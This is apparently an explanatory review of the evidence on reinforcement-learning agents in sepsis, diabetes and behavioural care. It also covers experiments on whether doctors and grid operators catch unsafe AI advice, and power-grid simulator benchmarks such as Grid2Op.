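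Gottesman and colleagues recommend using records more modestly, to look for small changes to current practice that are worth investigating further. A trial can then randomly assign patients to the policy's advice or to usual care, so that how sick they are no longer determines which they get.

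## Trials in patients

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so sicker patients are as likely to be in one group as the other. Random assignment would have removed the bias that made treatment look harmful in the invented example of 1,000 patients. It also tends to balance characteristics that nobody recorded, which reweighting old records cannot do.

The trials below in which a learning agent guided treatment were small and concerned diabetes, pain and exercise. For sepsis, the most informative evidence is indirect. Two larger trials tested general strategies that resemble what agents had recommended from old records, and neither strategy improved the trial's main outcome.

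### OVISS and the case for earlier vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, a hormone that tightens blood vessels through a different mechanism. They vary widely in when they add it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches roughly 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The doses below are in the same unit.

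In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. It learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, with a reward that combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The researchers then compared the learned rule with doctors' decisions in the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

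Under the rule, 87% of those patients would have started vasopressin, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Treatment would also have begun at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20, against 0.37) and slightly sooner after the onset of shock (four hours, against five). Even when the rule and the doctors both recommended vasopressin at some point, the starting hour matched for only 14% of patients. About 6,500 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin never received it.

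In the study's main result, the odds ratio for death was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) when care matched the rule. About 41% of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If the odds ratio applied to a patient's whole treatment, it would lower that rate to about 36%. But the researchers judged agreement hour by hour, and an hour in which the rule advised waiting and the doctor waited also counted as a match. The odds ratio therefore does not directly compare early and late vasopressin.

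Kalimouttou and colleagues ran more checks than most studies of this kind, and some of the results are worrying:

- With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant.
- When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1.
- A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both matching the rule and dying by a factor of about 1.46.

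The last requirement is not very hard to meet in intensive care. The agent had no information about the source of a patient's infection or how soon doctors brought that source under control, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size. Two further tests for associations that should not exist found none that were statistically significant, but one gave an odds ratio of 1.17 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, which is wide enough that the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

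The result is also better than earlier trials of vasopressin would suggest. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading AI studies, compares it with pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). As a relative risk, the OVISS result is about 0.88. In VASST, a large randomised trial from 2008, 35.4% of patients on vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 39.3% on norepinephrine alone, according to Critical Care Reviews. Chance could explain that difference, but patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, which is one reason to think an earlier start might help.

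### VASSPR randomises the starting threshold

Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before anyone used their rule at the bedside. A trial of a closely related question was already under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, which compared two thresholds for adding vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 under one strategy and 0.4 under the other.

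The researchers randomly assigned each hospital, rather than each patient, to a strategy for the first month, and the hospital then switched strategies every month. Each hospital therefore served as its own comparison, and a busy winter or a change in local practice would affect both strategies. The trial included every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock. Staff knew which strategy was in use.

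The computer system made the assigned threshold the default order and prompted doctors who had not ordered vasopressin. Doctors could still start it at another dose or not use it. The main analysis compared patients by the strategy in force when they entered the trial, whatever treatment they then received, which preserves the benefit of randomisation. Comparing only patients whose doctors followed the strategy would have lost that benefit, because doctors are likely to depart from a strategy for patients who worry them.

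The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in 28-day survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. The researchers thought this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients, and concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether shock gets worse.

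| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Past records | Hospitals randomised month by month |
| What decided the start | A learned rule using many measurements | One dose threshold, which doctors could override |
| Norepinephrine dose at the earlier start | 0.20 (median under the rule) | 0.1 |
| Norepinephrine dose at the later start | 0.37 (median under doctors) | 0.4 |
| Patients compared | 10,217 | 3,959 |
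| Deaths | Odds ratio 0.81 when care matched the rule | No significant difference |

"No significant difference" can mean that a treatment has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Europa Press gives neither the death rates nor a confidence interval for the difference, but the trial plan allows a rough estimate. Peltan and colleagues expected to enroll 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, but they enrolled 3,959. With that many patients and mortality near 33%, the margin of error for the difference is about three percentage points either way, or slightly more after accounting for similarities between patients at the same hospital. The trial could therefore have missed a true difference of one or two points.

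The effect of actually receiving vasopressin early could be larger than the effect of the strategy. Peltan and colleagues expected only about 70% of patients ever to need a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and the choice of threshold makes no difference to the others. Suppose that an early start cuts mortality by 5 points among the patients it can affect. Suppose too that 80% of those patients start early under one strategy, and 20% under the other because their doctors depart from it. The difference between the two groups would be

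$$5\times0.70\times(0.80-0.20)=2.1\text{ points}$$

The trial would probably have missed a difference that small. The percentages of patients who start early are invented, and the interpretation of the result depends heavily on the real ones. VASSPR is good evidence against a large benefit from early vasopressin if doctors mostly followed their assigned strategy. If they often ignored it, the trial mainly shows that telling hospitals to start early does not help.

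### What VASSPR does to the case for OVISS

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. That rule uses the time since shock began and the patient's organ failure score and lactate as well as the norepinephrine dose, so, unlike a fixed dose threshold, it can give different advice for two patients on the same dose.

If starting vasopressin early lowered mortality by 4 percentage points in half of patients and raised it by 4 points in the rest, a trial of early against late vasopressin for everyone would find no overall difference. A rule that could tell the two groups apart would start early only in those who benefit, which would lower overall mortality by 2 points.

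OVISS contains some support for this defence. Kalimouttou and colleagues examined three simple rules, which started vasopressin at a high lactate, at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. All three did worse than the doctors' decisions. But two of these rules start vasopressin only once the patient is on a very high dose of norepinephrine or has been in shock for half a day, so their poor results are weak evidence about a threshold of 0.1.

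I find the defence only partly convincing. A rule that recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients excludes few of them, so most of its advantage would have to come from timing. The rule's typical starting dose also lies between VASSPR's two thresholds. If timing mattered as much as the odds ratio of 0.81 suggests, there should probably have been some sign of it when the threshold moved from 0.4 to 0.1, unless many doctors ignored the threshold.

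VASSPR gives hospitals no reason to adopt early vasopressin as a general policy to save lives, but it leaves open whether the OVISS rule would help. Only a trial that randomised patients or hospitals to the rule's advice could settle that. If the rule lowered mortality from 33% to 31%, such a trial would need about 17,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

### ARISE FLUIDS and the AI Clinician's preference

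On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. ARISE FLUIDS, published in 2026, tested a broadly similar strategy in 1,000 adults with septic shock in emergency departments. One group received limited fluid and early vasopressors, and the other received more fluid and later vasopressors. The main outcome was how many of the first 90 days a patient spent alive and out of hospital.

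ReachMD reports a difference of 0.0 days between the groups. Pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, affected 0.6% of patients in the limited-fluid group and 5.0% in the other group. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 3 patients had it in the first and 25 in the second. Other adverse events were about equally common in both groups.

The result fits one part of the AI Clinician's advice, since less fluid spared some patients a complication that doctors can usually reverse, but it doesn't support the much larger claim that the advice would save lives. Comments by clinicians on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal suggest that the strategy might even increase deaths. One specialist pointed out that more patients in the early-vasopressor group had died by days 28 and 90, although chance could explain the difference, and complained that the main outcome obscures this. It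 counts days alive and out of hospital, so a patient who dies on the first day and one who survives but spends all 90 days in hospital both score zero. The specialist also noted that more than 1,000 eligible patients never entered the trial, so those who did may not be typical.

Like OVISS, ARISE FLUIDS tested a general tendency and not the agent itself. The AI Clinician sometimes recommended more fluid than doctors gave. It also learned from patients in intensive care, whereas the trial began in the emergency department, where patients have received less treatment and may respond differently to fluid.

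*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that two adequately large randomised trials showed no improvement in survival when doctors gave early vasopressors to everyone. It attributes the conflicting results of studies based on records to differences in how sick the patients were and to inconsistent definitions of "early". The review also suggests that early vasopressors may benefit patients whose blood vessels have relaxed severely and who will probably need a lot of vasopressor. A learning agent is supposed to be good at finding such patients. The review recommends that future trials enrol patients by their physiology instead of by how much time has passed, and such a trial could also test an agent's choices.

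### Sixteen patients on an agent's insulin doses

Insulin dosing is a lower-risk place to start than septic shock because staff can measure blood sugar within seconds, see the effect of a dose within hours, and easily correct brief episodes of low blood sugar. The dose still needs limits, and someone has to watch the patient.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an agent called RL-DITR on hospital patients. The agent learns to choose insulin doses by interacting with a model, trained on patient records, of how blood sugar responds to insulin. Before running a feasibility trial in 16 patients, the researchers compared the agent's doses with those of doctors and had experts review both without knowing which were which.

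Average daily blood sugar in those patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, a useful improvement. However, the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the fall was due to the agent. People who enter hospital with badly controlled diabetes get regular meals, frequent measurements and daily attention from staff, and their blood sugar often falls whoever chooses the insulin dose. Patients who join a study when their readings are unusually high also tend to have lower readings later by chance. The trial does show that the agent could be used in real care without obvious trouble in this small group.

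A trial with a comparison group could measure the agent's contribution, but the result would depend on the comparison chosen. An agent could do better than a ward where insulin doses often go unchanged and still be no better than specialists who adjust them every day.

### Agents that keep learning during behavioural care

In behavioural care, researchers have let agents learn online, because a poorly chosen phone call or text message does little harm. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the more substantial trials, which randomised 278 American veterans with chronic back pain to ten weeks of standard telephone therapy or to a programme run with an agent. Each week the agent chose a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call or a recorded message. It learned which contacts worked from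 the step counts and symptoms that patients reported every day.

After six months, 37% of patients in the agent's group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% in the standard group. The agent's programme also used less than half as much therapist time. Having only three options strongly limited the harm the agent could do. It could not prescribe a drug, write its own messages or do anything else the therapists had not prepared, so its worst possible error was to give a patient too little contact for a week.

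The trial compared two complete programmes, so it is hard to tell what the learning contributed. Daily reporting alone may have helped patients, and a fixed schedule of long calls, short calls and messages might have done as well. The same problem affects REINFORCE (Lauffenburger and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent personalised text messages to help people with diabetes take their medicine. Among 60 patients, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.7 to 27.1) in the group that received the messages than in the group that received none. The benefit might therefore have come from getting any reminders at all, rather than from the personalisation.

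A better comparison is with patients who receive the same messages in random order. The DIAMANTE trial (Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in 168 people with diabetes and depression, using text messages that encouraged walking. Daily steps increased more in the group whose messages the agent chose than in the group that received them at random. This is more direct evidence that the learning itself helped, although an increase in steps does not show that the messages prevented heart attacks.

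Online learning also needs its own limits. In Oralytics, a trial of prompts to brush teeth, the researchers kept the agent's probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80% (Trella and colleagues, 2024), so it still sometimes tried the other option even when the data strongly favored one. This does little harm when the choice is whether to send a reminder, and it lets researchers check afterwards whether the prompts worked. The same rule would be unacceptable for vasopressors, because the agent would have to give one patient in five a treatment that there was good reason to think was wrong.

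### Shadow running before the first patient

Before a trial starts, researchers can run an agent in shadow mode, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Doing this with live data exposes practical faults that don't show up in stored records. OVISS, for example, averaged each patient's measurements over an hour and filled gaps with the last known value. At the bedside, some of the hour's readings have not yet arrived when the decision is due, and a disconnected sensor can leave an old value in place long after the patient's condition has changed.

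Shadow running can also show how often an agent disagrees with doctors and whether it ever recommends something absurd. If a rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients on a unit where doctors now start it in 31%, the staff should know that before the trial begins. But the agent's advice isn't used to treat patients, so even a year of shadow running provides no evidence on whether following it would save lives.

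### When to stop a trial

Most large trials have an independent monitoring board that can see the results while the trial is running. VASSPR's board reviewed safety every six months. The safety outcomes included cardiac arrest, dangerous heart rhythms, and poor blood flow to the bowel, fingers or toes.

The board also made one formal check for effectiveness, in January 2025, using data from the trial's first eight months. It used the Haybittle–Peto criteria, which conventionally call for stopping early only if a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 trials of equally effective treatments. The threshold is strict because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a board checked five times and stopped at the usual threshold of one in 20, it would wrongly declare a difference between equal treatments about 14% of the time.

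A strict threshold can miss serious harm. If 1,000 patients had joined VASSPR by the interim check and about a third had died, the gap in mortality between the groups would have had to reach 9 or 10 percentage points to meet the conventional threshold. A strategy that raised mortality by 5 points would usually have passed. Boards therefore also review individual adverse events and can recommend stopping on safety grounds without waiting for the formal threshold. VASSPR's board recommended that the trial continue unchanged.

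If an agent learns online during a trial, it may treat early patients badly and later ones well, and an interim analysis may combine the two groups. The reverse is also possible and more dangerous, because good early results can hide a recent decline. The monitoring board needs results by version and date, and someone needs the authority to return to an earlier version.

Even a well-run trial can miss rare harms. If none of 16 patients has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Large trials can detect much rarer harms, but if early vasopressin killed one extra patient in 1,000, there would be only about two extra deaths among the roughly 2,000 patients in VASSPR's early group, far too few to notice. Monitoring therefore has to continue after a trial ends and a hospital adopts the treatment.

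Doctors' overrides can also hide harm. Suppose that one in 100 of an agent's recommended doses is dangerous and that doctors reject nine out of ten of the dangerous ones. Patients would then receive one dangerous dose per 1,000 recommendations, and the agent would appear ten times safer than it is. The trial would give a fair estimate for hospitals where doctors check the advice just as carefully, but it would underestimate the danger in a busier hospital where doctors accept the advice without checking it, or with a pump that the agent controls directly.

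## Experiments on whether clinicians and operators catch unsafe advice

Many plans for using a learning agent rely on a person to reject its bad advice, but few experiments have measured how often people do so. In the most realistic intensive care experiment, doctors stopped about five in six unsafe recommendations, though the conditions probably made the errors easier to catch than on a real ward.

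### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated intensive care unit

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 intensive care doctors for a mock ward round at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, all played by a mannequin, and had a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse.

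For each patient, the doctor first chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether they wanted a second opinion. A screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This question separates advice the doctor merely disagrees with from advice the doctor considers dangerous.

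The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, with four safe and two unsafe ones for each doctor. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The doctors believed that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

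| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% (about 44) | 83% (about 63) |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion afterwards | 36% | 57% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for unsafe advice that doctors rejected. That figure includes cases where the doctor asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the advice. A senior colleague would probably have rejected an extreme dose, but the experiment did not test this.

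Junior and senior doctors each stopped about four in five unsafe recommendations. But 70% of juniors asked for a second opinion, against 28% of seniors, so juniors may be less safe on a night shift with nobody senior available. Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

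A doctor can reject an extreme dose and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors whose prescriptions shifted most also tended to ask for help.

### Why the rate on a real ward could be lower

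Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to spot. The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients to care for. They chose their own dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them a comparison they would lack if a hospital displayed the advice immediately.

A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe. If the share in real use were 2%, a doctor would see 49 safe recommendations for every unsafe one and might stop looking closely. At the experiment's rejection rates, doctors reviewing 1,000 recommendations would reject about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one rejection in 18 would involve unsafe advice.

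Rejecting safe advice isn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctors' own first choices varied widely for the same patient. But if an agent's advice were better than usual care, rejecting 29% of it would lose some of the benefit.

### Explanations did not help doctors find errors

Designers often propose explanations to help people notice bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with gaze recordings from 19 of the doctors in the simulation. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. The doctors looked at the explanations slightly more often in unsafe cases, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Their ratings of how useful each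 explanation was did not match how much they looked at it.

An earlier experiment measured how much advice changes prescriptions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each worked through 16 sepsis cases on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

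AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour, or more than two litres if continued for a day. Adding the explanation made no real difference (85 mL an hour). Seeing other doctors' doses produced a shift of 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant, though their suggestions also differed in size from the AI's. Doctors who were enthusiastic about AI did not follow it noticeably more closely than sceptics. The experiment did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so it shows how much an agent could influence doctors but not whether they would resist unsafe advice.

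Explanations may even make errors harder to catch if they increase trust in both good and bad advice. Kahn, Perer and their co-authors (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians make AI-assisted sepsis decisions on real cases, and found that explanations generally raised confidence in the AI. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe a non-medical experiment in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but poor explanations increased its influence as much as good ones.

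### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested for it in the choice of antidepressants. Five experts rated the possible drugs for each invented patient. The researchers then showed clinicians either no recommendation or a recommendation for the best-rated or worst-rated drug, with various explanations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not keep the bad recommendations from misleading clinicians.

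Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In a radiology study, specialists rejected bad advice much more often than non-specialists but still sometimes accepted it.

The gap between 10% and 83% is too large for a single catch rate to apply everywhere. The studies differed in many ways, but much of the gap is plausibly because an intensive care doctor can recognise an extreme vasopressor dose at once, while a general practitioner may have no independent way to check a diagnosis of an unusual rash. A learning agent could make either kind of error. Restarting vasopressors in a patient recovering well from heart surgery should look odd to most specialists, but giving 500 mL of fluid looks ordinary even when the patient has unrecorded heart failure.

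*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is a protocol for testing whether clinicians can tell an AI adviser's treatment plans for ventilated patients from those of real clinicians. If they can't, the advice is at least plausible, which is useful to know before a trial. But a plausible plan can still be wrong, and an adviser is harder to supervise when its mistakes look like normal practice.

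People can also trust AI too little. Veeva's *Impact and safety of AI in decision making in the ICU*, a registry entry for a simulation study, notes that clinicians in earlier research frequently ignored AI alerts. Clinicians who dismiss most of what the system shows them will reject its bad advice, but without distinguishing it from the good advice.

### How much unsafe advice gets through

Suppose that 2% of an agent's recommendations are unsafe and that supervisors stop 80% of those. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the number of unsafe ones that get through is

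$$1{,}000\times0.02\times(1-0.80)=4$$

A 20-bed unit that receives advice on every patient every four hours gets 120 recommendations a day, so its clinicians would miss an unsafe one about once every two days.

This calculation treats all unsafe advice as equally dangerous and equally easy to recognise. If it isn't, the expected number of deaths is a sum over types of error:

$$D=\sum_i n_i(1-c_i)h_i$$

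Here $n_i$ is the number of unsafe recommendations of type $i$, $c_i$ is the share that supervisors stop, and $h_i$ is the chance that following one kills the patient. The invented example below covers 100,000 recommendations and has the same 2% error rate and 80% overall catch rate, but the most dangerous errors are the hardest to recognise.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
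| Unsafe recommendations | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share that supervisors stop | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Number that get through | 75 | 325 | 400 |
| Chance of death if followed | 1% | 20% | – |
| Expected deaths | 0.75 | 65 | about 66 |

Without supervision, expected deaths would be 115. If supervisors caught 80% of each type of unsafe advice, expected deaths would fall to 23. Here they catch 80% overall, but expected deaths fall only to 66 because most of what they catch was unlikely to kill anyone.

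A runtime shield may help less than expected. A shield that blocked every obvious error, for instance by capping the dose, would reduce the unsafe recommendations that get through from 400 to 325 and expected deaths from about 66 to 65. Supervisors would catch only 35% of the unsafe recommendations that reached them, down from 80%, because the remaining errors would all be subtle. Multiplying the shield's failure rate by the supervisors' original failure rate, as if the two were independent, would therefore make the combined system look far safer than it is.

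These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how the catch rate changes with the danger of the advice. The pattern could reverse in some settings, because a tenfold overdose is both very dangerous and easy to see. Festor and colleagues tested only extreme doses, so their 83% is evidence about the obvious column and almost no evidence about the subtle one.

### Operators in control rooms

The evidence for infrastructure is much thinner. In the largest control-room experiment described here, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 participants handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, such as a failed pressure controller. Everyone had on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause, the relevant steps, and an exact valve or pump setting supplied by a learning agent.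 If that setting fell outside a range calculated by a separate model built on expert knowledge, the panel showed the range instead.

The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported a lighter task load. Both groups had similar success in recovering the plant. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant), although the paper's abstract reports that the system improved it. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI panel focused more on its suggestions than on the procedures. When there were many alarms, they found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the agent's values precisely.

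Lower awareness could make it harder to notice a bad suggestion, but the experiment couldn't test this because Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's values as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. The group sizes, 23 and 25, don't add up to the total of 47. The group without AI had a better overall performance score, even though the paper defines that score by recovery time and the AI group had better recovery times.

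*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied GridOptions, a power-grid optimisation tool used in the control room of the transmission operator TenneT. All eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, took part. They completed every task, though some needed help, and their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. The three who also rated usability and workload reported almost no workload. The researchers point out that the test included no situations in which the tool gave poor advice.

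*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a less successful American test, in which one experienced power engineer solved simulated grid problems with and without a neural network's recommendations. He often disregarded the recommendations, was no faster with them, and showed signs of a slightly higher mental load. One reason was that the tool identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. The test exposed this design fault, but one participant is too few to establish how operators generally behave.

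AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, may eventually provide better evidence. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and protocols for assessing operators' trust and workload, but reports no results from operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, says the project runs until March 2027 and is developing software to predict when an agent will fail. Such warnings could direct operators' attention to the recommendations that need checking, if they also work for subtle errors.

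None of these control-room studies deliberately gave operators unsafe advice and measured how often they stopped it. The studies therefore provide no catch rate for a grid agent's safety case, and the figure for intensive care doctors is a poor substitute.

### Is human approval worth the delay?

The best argument for requiring approval is that people have information the agent lacks, such as the source of a patient's infection or a repair crew's plans. Review also takes a few minutes and has a large benefit, since the simulated ward round shows that doctors can stop most extreme errors.

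Operators can catch unsafe advice only if they have time to evaluate it. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) suggests switching actions in under three seconds and leaves the decision to the operator, who needs longer than that to evaluate them. This delay is acceptable for most congestion, which operators usually anticipate (GridOptions works up to 24 hours ahead), but not for a collapse as fast as Spain's.

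Workload is a harder objection because organizations often buy the system to save time. Scientific American reports that supporters of a Utah pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions say it gives providers more time, while physician associations oppose removing human oversight. Keeping a doctor in charge but allowing only a few seconds per recommendation would address neither concern. Doctors would probably notice errors more easily if they were asked to choose a dose before seeing the agent's, as Festor and colleagues did. But at three minutes per decision, the 20-bed unit's 120 daily recommendations would take six hours of a doctor's time.

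That practice might also preserve skill. A doctor who has approved an agent's doses for years may no longer be able to tell when one is wrong, so the catch rate could fall without any change in the agent. The experiments above can't show whether this happens, because they lasted a few days at most. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) studies the problem in simulated parking and racing by measuring how well people drive without assistance after practising with it. Hospitals and control rooms could similarly hold regular unaided sessions in a simulator and include some deliberately unsafe recommendations among the normal ones. Measuring their own staff's catch rate would be more useful than assuming it is 80%, especially if the planted errors included subtle ones.

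## Simulator studies of power grid control

Most of the evidence about learning agents on power grids comes from simulators, mainly Grid2Op. As *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, an agent can't learn by trial and error on a real network.

### Relieving an overloaded line

Operators have to keep every line within its thermal limit, hold the voltage in a safe range, balance generation with demand and meet the N-1 rule. The N-1 rule is demanding, as a hypothetical town illustrates. The town imports 240 MW over three lines, which share the current in the ratio 5:4:3.

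| Line | Limit | Flow | Loading | Loading if line B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 MW | 100 MW | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| B | 100 MW | 80 MW | 0.80 | – |
| C | 100 MW | 60 MW | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Line A is overloaded. The operator could pay a power station in the town to produce 30 MW more, which engineers call redispatch. Imports would fall to 210 MW and line A's loading to 0.97. But if line B then failed, line A would have to carry 131 MW, a loading of 1.46. The town can withstand the loss of any one line only if it imports at most 144 MW, so the station would have to produce 96 MW more than it does now.

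Splitting a substation might relieve line A far more cheaply, but the operator would have to find the right split. By default, Grid2Op lets an agent change only one substation and one line per step, and the agent must wait before changing the same equipment again.

### The competitions

RTE, which built Grid2Op, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the first grid had 20 lines. Later rounds added larger grids, planned maintenance, attacks on lines and more wind and solar power.

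Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, analyse the second 2020 round of the challenge, which they organised. The round had two tracks. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents faced mixes of generation they had not trained on. Each agent ran 24 one-week scenarios, and a week ended early if any customer lost supply. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a controller that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs.

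The winner, a team from Baidu, scored 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The organisers' rule-based system scored about 25 for robustness. No team earned any of the points for cutting costs. There were also 9 robustness scenarios, out of 24, that no team completed, and nearly all of those 9 were in winter, when demand is high. The organisers picked scenarios to cover a range of problems, so these results don't predict how often a real grid would fail, but an average of 59 is clearly compatible with many blackouts.

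It is also unclear how much of the success came from learning. Four of the top five teams on each track used reinforcement learning, but all of the top ten tested candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one. A system with no learning, which searched a list of 200 switching actions, came second on the adaptability track with a score of 49.32. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the teams in second and third place in 2022 also used no learning.

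The 2021 round let agents call for help by raising an alarm. An agent earned points for raising one in the right region shortly before a failure, and a cap on alarms stopped it from raising them constantly.

### Survival over a month

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RL2Grid*, with staff from the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO. Episodes last a month, or about 8,000 steps, unless the grid fails first. The simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps.

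The table shows how much of the month agents survived when they trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and had 50 switching actions to choose from. Some agents also followed a simple rule. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. Under the recovery rule, the agent uses such periods to return the grid to its original layout.

| Grid | Learning alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
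|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and attacks | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, attacks and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules helped everywhere, but on the larger grids no agent averaged more than about eight days. Marchesini and colleagues capped each training run at 48 hours, so the agents might do better with longer training.

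van der Sar and colleagues compared learning with simpler controllers over the same length of time on a 14-substation grid. Their greedy controller learns nothing. When a line nears its limit, it simulates every available action and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest loading.

| Controller | Survival without attacks | Survival with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
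| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% |
| Agent trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Agent trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

Greedy search outperformed the agents in both conditions. Even after the researchers combined the best settings from all their experiments, the agents reached only 96.9% and 8.6%. The agents' advantage is speed. They take about 2 milliseconds per decision, while greedy search takes 370. The difference hardly matters on a small grid with five-minute steps, but with 65,000 actions, greedy search would need at least three minutes per decision.

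Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. With no control actions, the grid survived 20.9% of the month here but only 10.5% in the tests by Zetto and colleagues, who also used a 14-substation grid.

### Harder conditions or unfamiliar ones?

Most of the first agent's fall from 87.3% to 4.7% seems to come from attacks making the task harder, rather than from distribution shift, even though the agent had never met an attack in training. The agent that trained with attacks survived only 5.7%, and greedy search, which involves no training, fell almost as steeply. Unfamiliarity may account for only about one percentage point of the first agent's drop, though this estimate is rough because the second agent learned so poorly.

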